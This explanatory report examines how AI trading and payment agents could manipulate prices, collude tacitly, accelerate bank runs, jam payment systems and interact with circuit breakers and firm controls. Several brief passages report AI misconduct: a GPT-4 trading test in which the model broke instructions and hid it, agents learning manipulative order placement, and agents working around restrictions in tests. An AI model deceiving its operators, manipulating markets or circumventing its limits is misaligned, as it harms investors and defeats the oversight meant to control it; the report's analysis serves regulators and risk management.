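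An agent trained only to make money could learn that placing large orders and then cancelling them tends to move the price in its favour. Its developers would not have asked for this and might not know about it. Investigators could read the agent's written reasoning, if it produced any, but Vaid notes that such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. They could also ask whether the firm ignored warning signs, which is easier to establish than what an AI model intended.

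Tacit collusion is even harder to fit into the law. Under competition law, collusion generally has to involve an agreement or at least some communication, and the programs in Dou and colleagues' study had neither. Fortune (2025) reported the researchers' view that such research can help regulators find gaps in the existing rules.

One remedy is to judge conduct by its effects. The UK's civil rules on market abuse already partly do this, since an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to mislead other traders, even without proof of intent. This would deal with the agent that places and cancels large orders. It would do little about two agents that each buy 3,000 shares when they could have bought 4,000, because no trader has a duty to buy more and a small order misleads nobody. Rules based on effects can also catch innocent people if they are too broad, such as the managers of a pension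 fund that has to sell a large holding, which may push the price down as much as a manipulator would.

Danielsson and Uthemann point out that fines, damaged reputations and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm. Penalties can still influence the people who choose its goal and decide whether to use it, and Hall thinks the manager of a trading system must answer for what it does. Penalties will work best where managers can find out in advance how the system behaves.

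Hall therefore wants firms to test agents in simulated markets alongside other learning agents, and to expose them to extreme conditions to find hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. Testing would have to continue after an agent starts trading, because it may change as it learns or as other agents influence it. He also suggests training agents on the regulators' rule book, much as Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles. He says it is difficult to check that an agent has learned to comply with the rules and not merely to avoid getting caught. This matters because the model in the GPT-4 test was given instructions, broke them and hid that it had done so.

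Regulators could reduce collusion by changing the market itself, without proving anyone's intent, but the right change depends on how the agents collude. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, less random trading made punishment more effective, which increased the collusion that relies on it, but also reduced the learning mistakes that cause the other kind of collusion. A reform that made prices easier to read might therefore reduce one kind and increase the other. Regulators would need to make some agents stop colluding in a test market and watch how the others respond before choosing a remedy.

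The most cautious approach Hall describes is for firms to use AI to find patterns worth trading on, then have people turn those patterns into ordinary trading algorithms with fixed rules. He understood this to be common practice already in 2024. The firm gives up some flexibility, but its managers can read what the program will do, and so can an investigator who later needs to establish what the managers intended.

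## Could AI agents set off bank runs or payment failures?

AI agents could make bank runs faster, and perhaps more common, without colluding or breaking any rule. Nobody has yet traced a real run to them, so the evidence on how they would behave comes from simulations. Runs by people can already be fast, and the authorities had less than two days to respond to the one on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

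### Why it can be rational to run

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit and keeps little as cash. Suppose 100 customers have deposited $1 million each, and the bank has $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans. The borrowers will repay in full over several years, but if the bank has to sell the loans quickly, it will get only 75% of their value, or $60 million. The bank therefore owes its customers $100 million but can pay out at most $80 million today.

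The first 20 customers to withdraw cost the others nothing, because the bank pays them from the cash it holds. After that, it must sell $1.33 million of loans to raise each $1 million.

| Customers who withdraw today | Loans left | Owed to the other customers | Share they can get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $80 million | $80 million | 100% |
| 50 | $40 million | $50 million | 80% |
| 65 | $20 million | $35 million | 57% |
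| 80 | None | $20 million | 0% |

A customer who expects only a few others to withdraw should stay and earn interest, but one who expects 50 to withdraw should quickly do the same, even if every loan is sound. Either expectation comes true if enough customers share it.

In *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*, Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024) stress that a bank losing deposits slowly has time to borrow elsewhere or sell assets in an orderly way. If the bank in the example had a month and could sell its loans for 98% of their value, it could pay out $98.4 million.

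### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, served mainly technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term mortgage securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Deposit insurance in the US covers up to $250,000, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

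On Wednesday 8 March the bank's parent company announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The next day several venture capital firms emailed and texted the companies they had invested in, advising them to withdraw their money (Financial History, 2023). Customers withdrew more than $40 billion that day, a quarter of all deposits (Bloomberg, *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits*, 2026), or about $1 billion every 15 minutes over a ten-hour day.

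The bank told its supervisors overnight that it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed it that morning, before customers could withdraw most of that money. The authorities then guaranteed the uninsured deposits too, because they thought more banks would probably suffer runs otherwise, according to *Bank Regulation*, a review by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending programme, which had about $74 billion in loans outstanding by 19 April.

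### When agents manage deposits

Banks depend partly on customers not paying much attention. *AI and the future of retail financial services*, the report of the Mills Review (Mills, 2026), says that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. Krogstrup and colleagues expected AI tools that could automatically move deposits according to a customer's instructions on interest rates and safety, and perhaps open the new accounts too. Such a tool would earn the customer more interest in normal times, but it could also withdraw the money from a bank at any hour.

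US congressman Bill Foster told regulators in June 2026 that Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours if its customers had used AI agents, Banking Dive reported. He imagines customers giving their agents standing orders to withdraw at the first rumour of trouble. A run may take longer at banks that check large transfers or limit their size. But an hour-long run at night could still end before anyone with the authority to close the bank woke up.

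Companies' agents may matter most, because companies hold many of the large uninsured deposits. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes agents that could move a firm's idle cash between bank accounts and stablecoins around the clock, and warns that a manipulated or badly configured agent could move real assets quickly.

The economist Simon Johnson expects most investors to rely on between two and five powerful AI models, and so to rush to pull their money out at the same time. In testimony to Congress, Johnson (2025) also argued that trying to keep a human in the loop would be futile because people react too slowly. This argument is serious for uninsured depositors, since waiting for a person's approval could put them further back in the queue to withdraw. It is weaker for insured depositors, who lose little by waiting.

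Agents could also make some runs less likely. An agent managing $1 million could spread it over four US banks so that deposit insurance covered all of it. This is less practical for a company with $100 million, which would need 400 banks.

### Two kinds of agent, two kinds of run

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested how AI investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund. Fifty investors have $1 each in the fund, and 30 of them can leave early. Anyone who leaves early gets $1, but the fund must sell $1.25 of assets to pay it. Those who stay share what remains, which then grows or shrinks depending on the economy.

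Suppose each investor would get $1.20 if everyone stayed. If 20 left, the others would get exactly $1 each, and if 29 left, about 79 cents. An investor who leaves gets $1, so staying pays more only if fewer than 20 others leave. If the amount each investor would get when everyone stayed were less than $1, everyone should leave, and if it were more than about $1.53, everyone should stay whatever the others did.

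Some of the simulated investors were Q-learning programs, which learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. Programs of the same type colluded in Dou and colleagues' market. Other investors were copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, which read a description of the fund and reasoned about it. Both kinds chose correctly when the economy was very weak or very strong.

In between, the Q-learning programs all left when the payoff was below about $1.12 and all stayed when it was above that. The language models split, although they had identical instructions. In their written reasoning, some predicted that the rest would choose what was best for everyone, so they stayed. Others left because they predicted caution or treated the other models' choices as a coin toss. Copies of one model can therefore disagree when the right choice depends on what the other copies will do, even though DeepSeek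 agents all sold in response to a false headline in Wang and Saxena's tests.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing to those who stayed, while keeping the average payoff the same. The language models compared averages and hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning programs now left even when the average payoff from staying was well above $1.53.

The reason is the hot stove effect, named after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Bad luck put some of Dou and colleagues' programs off large orders in the same way. Suppose leaving always pays $1, while staying pays $2 four times out of five and otherwise nothing, an average of $1.60. After each result, the program moves its score for staying a tenth of the way towards that result. Five failures in a row lower the score from 1.60 to 0.94, which is less than the $1 for leaving.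 That happens once in 3,125 sets of five rounds on average, but the programs play many thousands of rounds. Each program that gives up on staying also lowers the payoff for the rest.

The problem got worse in a version closer to a bank, where all the investors could leave and the fund paid them in order until the money ran out. It got better when a failed fund paid 75 cents instead of nothing, again with the same average payoff. The programs then stopped leaving when staying was clearly better. Protection against large losses may therefore reduce runs by agents of this kind as well as by people.

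The language models became more predictable when each received a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength. Each reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below a certain level, and left when its own estimate did. Real agents that read the same public news might be less predictable.

The experiment used only one language model and did not test speed. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a bank-run game in which 15 language-model depositors repeatedly decide whether to withdraw everything or stay. In some versions they can also make binding commitments, which might give them the shared expectations that the copies of DeepSeek lacked.

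### What slows a run

Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to run. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the 2023 bank failures with language models as depositors. Insurance reduced withdrawals, but 34.5% of insured depositors still withdrew, compared with 81.3% of uninsured ones.

Insurance also cannot protect a bank from withdrawals by its uninsured customers. If 60 of the 100 customers in the first example had full insurance and stayed, the other 40 could still withdraw $40 million. To pay them, the bank would have to sell $26.7 million of loans. That would leave $53.3 million to cover the $60 million it owed the insured customers, and the insurer would have to make up the difference.

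A transfer limit slows withdrawals by people as well as agents. If customers could move only 20% of their balance each day, no more than $20 million could leave on the first day. The bank could pay that in cash and would have until the next day to find more. But the limit might prevent a company from paying its staff, and an agent that expected a limit would have a reason to withdraw before it took effect. A bank could limit only agents if it made them all use one controlled "choke point", as Athinathan recommends in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, but customers who logged in themselves could then withdraw their money before those who relied on agents.

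The central bank can lend against the loans so that the bank does not have to sell them cheaply. The bank in the example could pay everyone with $80 million from the central bank. But the central bank must know what the bank can offer as security. Foster points out that a three-month-old report is no use when a run begins at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, so he wants regulators to have live data.

Johnson would rather make banks rely less on borrowed money, including deposits. If shareholders had supplied $20 million of the bank's $100 million, the bank would owe customers only $80 million. It could raise that much quickly, so nobody would need to run, however fast the agents were. But the Systemic Risk Council, which Johnson co-chairs, asks for at least 8% of a bank's funding to come from shareholders, far less than the 20% in this example.

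All these protections have drawbacks. Krogstrup and colleagues note that insurance and emergency loans can encourage banks to take risks at public expense, and that requiring banks to hold more cash or government bonds leaves them less to lend.

### When banks hold payments back

Payments can also fail because banks are too careful with their cash. In many countries, banks settle large payments one at a time using money they hold at the central bank. A cash manager at each bank decides how much to set aside for the day's payments and which to send first. Setting aside more is expensive, but a smaller amount can delay payments.

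Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave this job to OpenAI's o3 model in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, published by the Bank for International Settlements. They ran each of three situations ten times.

| Situation | Usual decision | Runs with that decision |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, an urgent $10 payment possible later | Delay both payments | 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment later | Send only the $1 | 9 |
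| Decide how much to set aside for payments that incoming money will probably cover | Set aside $5 | 8 |

The model's consistency doesn't show that its choices were right. In the second situation, sending $1 left too little for the urgent payment if the incoming $2 didn't arrive. If the incoming money did arrive, the model could have sent the $2 payment instead and still had $10. In the first situation, it delayed both payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 1%. Whether that was sensible depends on the cost of delay, which the instructions did not give.

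Such caution could be harmful if every bank's agent shared it. Suppose banks A, B and C each have $10 million, and A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million, and C owes A $10 million. If A pays B, B can pay C and C can pay A, and all three end the day with $10 million. If each waits in case something urgent comes up, nobody gets paid. Aldasoro and Desai tested only one agent at a time, so they could not see whether this would happen, but they list synchronised behaviour among the risks.

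In another test, an agent completed a questionnaire about payment decisions by itself. It tended to ask for human help with suspicious requests, such as several $50 million transfers for a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. Asking for help in such cases would help stop fraud but not gridlock, in which each delayed payment looks ordinary.

### From the user's permission to the final payment

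An agentic payment starts with a mandate, the permission a person gives an agent in advance. For example, someone might tell an agent to buy a train ticket from London to Cardiff this evening for no more than £60. The agent chooses a train and sends the seller an order with proof of the mandate. The buyer's bank or card company then checks the payment, and the money moves if it approves. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* notes that such payments can use existing accounts and card networks.

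An agent can also pay without a bank account. Any person or program with the secret key to a stablecoin wallet can make payments from it. With a system called x402, a website answers an agent's request for data with a price and a standard web code meaning "payment required". The agent pays from its wallet, and the website sends the data.

*AgentBank* (2026) proposes a bank built from smart contracts, where agents could spend deposits within limits that their owners set and the blockchain enforces. The bank would keep only part of the deposits in reserve and invest the rest, so it could suffer a run. The proposal notes that public blockchain records speed up runs, as they did when Terra collapsed, and that automated depositors increase the danger.

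People can intervene at different points depending on how the agent pays:

| Stage | Card or bank account | Stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | The owner can refuse, narrow or cancel the mandate | The owner can limit the money in the wallet or, with suitable software, each payment |
| When the agent chooses | The owner can insist on approving the purchase | The same, if the wallet's software allows it |
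| Before the money moves | The bank or card company can decline or delay the payment | There may be no company in between to stop it |
| Afterwards | The owner can dispute a card payment, but a bank transfer is harder to recover | The recipient can send the money back, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but the payment itself is normally final |

Cancelling an agent's mandate can be difficult. Mills found no standard way for UK consumers to give an agent limited authority across different financial services, and the rules for withdrawing permission vary between platforms. An owner might cancel an agent's access to one account and forget that it can still spend from another. UK payment rules also assume that a person approves each payment, and it is still unclear who bears the loss when an agent gets a payment wrong.

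Checking every payment may soon be impractical. The Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026, according to Mills. An error rate of one in 10,000 would have meant 12,000 mistakes that week. Cardholders could dispute many such mistakes afterwards, but the safest protection for stablecoin users is to put no more in the wallet than they can afford to lose.

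## Do circuit breakers work, and would they work on AI agents?

Circuit breakers reliably halt trading, but prices may keep falling when it resumes. They work best when the pause brings in buyers, money or better information. AI agents that restart with the same model and data may start selling again immediately.

Shareholders can start a run, much as bank depositors do, because each wants to sell before the others push the price down. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as regulators' standard response to such runs, but one that researchers have studied too little.

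### The rules in US share markets

US exchanges stop trading in all shares and share options if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous close. The 7% and 13% halts last 15 minutes, and each can happen only once a day and must start before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time of day closes the market for the rest of the day.

The exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error, as the New York Stock Exchange recounts in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). The first rules, from 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 or 400 points, which at the time meant about 12% or 19%. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped after a fall of only 4.54%, although the exchanges had raised the thresholds that year. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen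 far enough to close the market for the day. In 1998 the exchanges set the first threshold at 10%. That proved too high for the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a market-wide halt. The current thresholds date from 2012.

After the flash crash, the exchanges also introduced price bands for individual shares, under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which Wang and Saxena imitated in their simulated market. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the rules. If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, that average is the reference price, and the shares can trade only within 5% of it, from $95 to $105.

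Now a big seller fills every buy order down to $95. The unsold shares stay in the order book as an offer to sell at $95, which puts the share in a "limit state". People can still trade at $95, but no lower. If buyers take all the shares offered at $95 within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels the offer, trading continues. If not, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The exchange then reopens it with an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price.

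The band follows the market in steps, because the reference price changes only when the five-minute average has moved at least 1% from it. If the average slips to $99.50, the reference price stays at $100. If the average drops to $98, the band becomes $93.10 to $102.90. A steady fall can therefore lower the band, as in the simulated false-headline crashes. Most smaller companies have a 10% band, and shares at $3 or less have wider ones.

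Pauses of this kind are routine. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day, most of them in smaller companies' shares. About nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. These counts don't show what prices would have done without the bands.

### Nights and early mornings

The bands were designed for a market that closed at 4 p.m., but trading now continues through most of the night. US exchanges were due to start overnight trading on Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). A temporary band applies in those hours under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

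| New York time | Band for a large company's share | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | None | No |
| 9:30 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 5%, moves with the price | Yes |
| 3:35 p.m. to 4 p.m. | 10%, moves with the price | Yes |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | None | No |
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | 20%, fixed for the night | No |

If a share closed at $100 and its last trade before 7:45 p.m. was at $98, it can trade overnight anywhere from $78.40 (20% below the lower price) to $120 (20% above the higher one). Trading doesn't pause automatically if the price reaches either limit. The exchange that lists the share can halt trading in it, but the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends.

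In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges explain that they left the early morning without price bands because companies often publish results then, and prices need room to react. They plan to replace the fixed overnight band with a moving one once they have data. Until then, agents that trade overnight will do so with few other traders in the market and only loose limits on price moves.

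### August 2015: pauses that kept repeating

On the morning of 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent US share prices down sharply at the opening. The price bands repeatedly paused trading in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 funds. Trading in exchange-traded products was halted 1,278 times that day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

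Gerig and Murphy traced the price swings to a surge in trading and a simultaneous withdrawal of liquidity. Trading pauses were about five times as likely in the quarter of funds with the largest drops in liquidity as in the quarter with the smallest.

The results were uneven even among three funds that all track the S&P 500. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares the gap between the best buy and sell prices in each. In two of the funds, the gap grew to about six times its usual size. Trading in the third fund paused twice, and between the pauses its gap grew to more than 250 times its usual size.

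The pauses may have caused the gap, because a market maker that buys a fund normally protects itself by selling something similar, and it can't do that safely if another pause might leave it with only half of the trade done. The gap may instead have caused the pauses. Trading in one fund paused 11 times that day, which suggests that five minutes was often too short to bring the market makers back. The exchanges have since changed how they set the first reference price of the day when a share opens without a trade.

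### January 2016: a breaker that lasted four days

After violent swings in Chinese share prices in 2015, China's regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. According to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), the index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule, with only seven minutes of trading between the first halt and the second. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

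Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market. Much of the failure was due to the design. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that one more small fall would lock them in until the next day. The US thresholds of 1997 were also close together, and the New York Stock Exchange suggested in its filing that this may have added to the selling.

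### March 2020: four halts in ten days

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US had used its market-wide trading halts on only one day. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

| March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
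| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Trading halted and reopened smoothly. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers found that volatility soon fell after trading resumed, to about the level of other turbulent days that spring, but it could not tell how much of that drop the halts caused.

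*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* measures changes against a comparison group. It reports that immediately after the halts, prices swung more and the gap between buy and sell prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that the halts helped, though its members run them. These results are compatible if trading was briefly chaotic after reopening but the pause gave bargain hunters time to arrive.

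The halts did not stop the fall, and on three of the four days the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. The fall did not need to be stopped, because the news about the pandemic was a good reason for shares to be worth less. Hui Chen, one of the researchers who described the Chinese episode, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold. Chen thought the market would probably have been fine without halts.

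### The magnet effect

A halt can cause selling before it begins, because traders who expect it want to get out first. People call this the magnet effect because the selling pulls the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

Investors can have reason to sell before a trading halt even if they aren't panicking. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors behave sensibly but trading stops if the price falls far enough. In the 2017 version, optimists and pessimists disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more. While the market is open, the optimists can limit their losses by selling as the price falls. Once it closes they can't, and a further fall in value could leave them unable to repay. They therefore sell shares to reduce their borrowing before the market closes,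 and the pessimists have to buy those shares.

Suppose optimists think a share is worth $95, pessimists think it is worth $93, and the optimists own 80% of the wealth in the market. Without a breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two views, weighted by wealth:

0.8 × $95 + 0.2 × $93 = $94.60

If trading stops at $93, the optimists sell as the price nears that level, and at closure the price depends only on the pessimists' view. The market closes at $93, but without the breaker the share would have traded at $94.60. If each group owned half the wealth, the price without a breaker would be $94, so the breaker would lower it by $1 instead of $1.60. The effect is larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

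In this model, the market stays closed until the end of the trading period, which is more like a halt at China's 7% threshold or the American 20% one than a 15-minute halt. The model also leaves out the errors and confusion that a pause might correct, so it shows the drawbacks of a breaker better than its benefits.

Chen and colleagues studied trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a circuit-breaker threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The magnet effect would produce this pattern, but it is hard to separate from ordinary turbulence, because a market close to its threshold has usually just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to be turbulent with or without a breaker.

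The exchanges' working group saw no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and got no closer to the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell past 7% but never reached 13%. This evidence is weak because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left traders little time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

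*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect for price limits on individual Chinese shares, though it notes that earlier studies disagree. Traders can still trade at the limit price, so they may worry less about getting stuck than they would before a halt. The magnet effect is probably real when a long closure is near, as it was in China after the first halt, and weak when traders face only a 15-minute break.

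### What a pause does for agents

The traditional case for a pause assumes that people will use it. *Critical Market Crashes* describes the argument that brokers need time to contact their clients, who can then give new instructions or put up more money. The feedback gain from the 1987 example shows how much this could help. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 7%, trading stops, and the gain is 0.6, meaning that each 1% fall forces enough selling to lower prices by another 0.6%. If nothing changes during the halt, the selling resumes afterwards and prices fall by 7% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 17.5%, in total. If half of the indebted funds find enough money to avoid selling, the gain drops to 0.3 and the total fall is 7% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 10%. The total fall would also be 10% if new buyers halved the effect of each sale on the price.

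An agent cannot usually raise money for its principal. If it resumes trading after the pause with the same model, the same headline and a bigger loss, it will probably sell again. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates much simpler automated traders, and in that simulation the period in which faulty orders arrive keeps running during a halt. A halt of this kind helps only if it outlasts the fault, and an agent's mistaken belief does not expire on its own.

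A trading pause is most likely to help when a false report has moved the price. Five minutes is enough for a company to deny a rumour and for an agent to read the denial, if the agent looks for it. An agent that stored the original headline in its notes and checks only the price would miss the denial. At 3 a.m. there may be nobody at the company to issue one, and overnight trading has no automatic pause anyway.

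Agents may also use the pause to prepare more selling. During the March 2020 halts, several exchanges accepted new orders and held them for the reopening. Four hundred agents could each add a sell order to the queue within seconds. The reopening auction reduces this danger because it sets one price for everyone and buyers can see beforehand that sellers outnumber them. But it still needs buyers who have money and disagree with the agents. If most buyers also rely on agents built on the same model, the auction may only produce the same fall in one step.

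Still, a pause can sometimes work without human intervention. During the flash crash, E-mini futures prices steadied after a five-second pause. That was far too short for anyone to phone a client, so most of the traders who responded in time must have been programs. A five-second pause would help much less with language-model agents that take minutes to reach a decision.

Speed also affects whether agents would strengthen the magnet effect. The thresholds are public and exact, so an agent trained for profit could learn to sell shortly before the 7% threshold, particularly if it used borrowed money. A slow agent would often be too late to sell before the halt, and one with no debts and no need for cash has little reason to avoid a 15-minute halt. Researchers could test this by running the same agents in a simulated market with and without a breaker.

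Chen would rather have regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading than rely on price alone. This would work well for AI agents, because regulators may see many identical sell orders before the price has fallen 7%, and agents would find it harder to sell ahead of a halt without a published threshold. But investors would also find it harder to plan for a halt, and regulators would have to defend every halt that turned out to be unnecessary.

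### Halting linked markets together

Stopping one market can move the selling to another. Each time the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger a halt in March 2020, share exchanges stopped automatically, but staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where index futures trade, halted trading there by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and the exchange let the trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. These numbers are small for such large markets, but software that can switch from shares to futures by itself could do a lot in a minute.

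Some of the gaps are deliberate. Futures trade overnight, and before three of the four halts they had already fallen 5%, the overnight limit at the time. Anyone who still wanted to sell had to wait for the share market to open, which may help explain why shares traded for only one second before the halt on 16 March. The futures exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also now reopens futures five minutes before a share halt ends, so that traders have a recent price when shares reopen. Agents with access to futures could also trade during those five minutes.

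It is hard to see who could halt trading on all crypto exchanges at once, because the same coin trades in many countries and some exchanges run largely on smart contracts. An exchange that pauses alone can hurt customers who also have positions elsewhere.

Suppose a trader has bet $10,000 on a rise in bitcoin at exchange A and $10,000 on a fall at exchange B, with a deposit of $1,000 at each. Whatever the price does, the gain on one bet should match the loss on the other. Then A pauses trading, and the price rises 9% everywhere else. B's software closes the losing bet, and the trader loses $900. The trader can't collect the matching gain while A is paused, and loses that too if the price drops back before A reopens.

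## Can a firm limit, supervise and switch off its own agents?

A firm can cap the orders its agents send and cancel any that are still unfilled, and US and EU rules already require much of this. Having people check what the agents decide is much harder. Switching an agent off can leave the firm with investments that nobody is managing.

### One order, from the agent to the exchange

Circuit breakers act only after prices have moved a long way, but a firm can step in before an agent's order reaches the exchange. Suppose a fund gives an agent $1 million and tells it to buy $50,000 worth of a $10 share, or 5,000 shares. The agent mixes up dollars and shares and tries to buy 50,000 shares for $500,000. Five controls might help:

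| Control | When it acts | Effect on the mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| Spending mandate | Before the agent starts | None, because the agent may spend up to $1 million |
| Human approval | Before the order leaves the firm | Stops it if the approver notices the extra zero |
| Hard limit of $100,000 an order | Before the order leaves the firm | Rejects it |
| Monitoring | While the order is trading | Alerts staff to an unusually large purchase |
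| Kill switch | When a person or an automatic trigger uses it | Cancels the part that has not traded, but the fund keeps the shares it has bought |

The hard limit on order size is the most dependable of these controls because it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention. But if the agent splits a $500,000 purchase into ten orders of $50,000, each order passes. The firm also needs a limit on the total, such as $200,000 a day in any one share, which would reject the fifth order.

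Hard limits check an order's size and price, not whether the trade is sensible. If an agent decided to sell 300 shares because of a false headline, the order would pass every check in the table except perhaps human approval. This is why hard limits sometimes took effect too late in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes.

AI agents have sometimes worked around restrictions in tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A firm should therefore make sure that an agent has no permission to change its hard limits and no route to the exchange that bypasses them.

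### What the rules require

The main US rule on these controls is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced it for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contains the full text. The EU equivalent, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers investment firms that use trading algorithms and is more detailed.

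| | US market access rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | Credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole; blocks on orders with the wrong price or size and on apparent duplicates | Limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages sent to an exchange |
| Repeated trades | No specific rule | After a set number of repeats, the system switches off until a designated person restarts it |
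| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and independent risk staff both watch live, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | No mention of a kill switch | The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on every exchange |
| After a stop | No specific rule | The firm must have a plan for its remaining orders and positions |
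| Customers' orders | The broker keeps "direct and exclusive control" of the limits, with narrow exceptions | Orders pass through limits that only the firm providing access can change |
| Yearly check | The chief executive certifies the controls | Senior management approves a self-assessment |

The rule on customers' orders matters most for agents that belong to a broker's customers. A customer may give an agent careless instructions or turn off approval, but neither the customer nor the agent can loosen the broker's limits. An agent that trades crypto from its own wallet may not go through a broker, in which case nobody is required to apply such limits.

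Both sets of rules are older than today's AI agents. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how the EU rules apply to AI. If software decides the price, timing or size of an order, the rules apply even if a person signs off on the order. A firm that buys an algorithm must also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. UK firms work under similar rules, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

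The rules let firms choose the size of their limits. A limit far above a firm's normal trading may comply with the rules but stop very little, as Citigroup found in 2022.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. No AI agent took part, but an agent filling in the same form could make the same mistake.

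According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. Citigroup's trading system then rejected $7 billion and, once selling had begun, suspended another $163 billion. An algorithm was selling the remaining $26 billion or so in small pieces over the day, and had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. By then an index of European shares had dropped just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it nearly £28 million.

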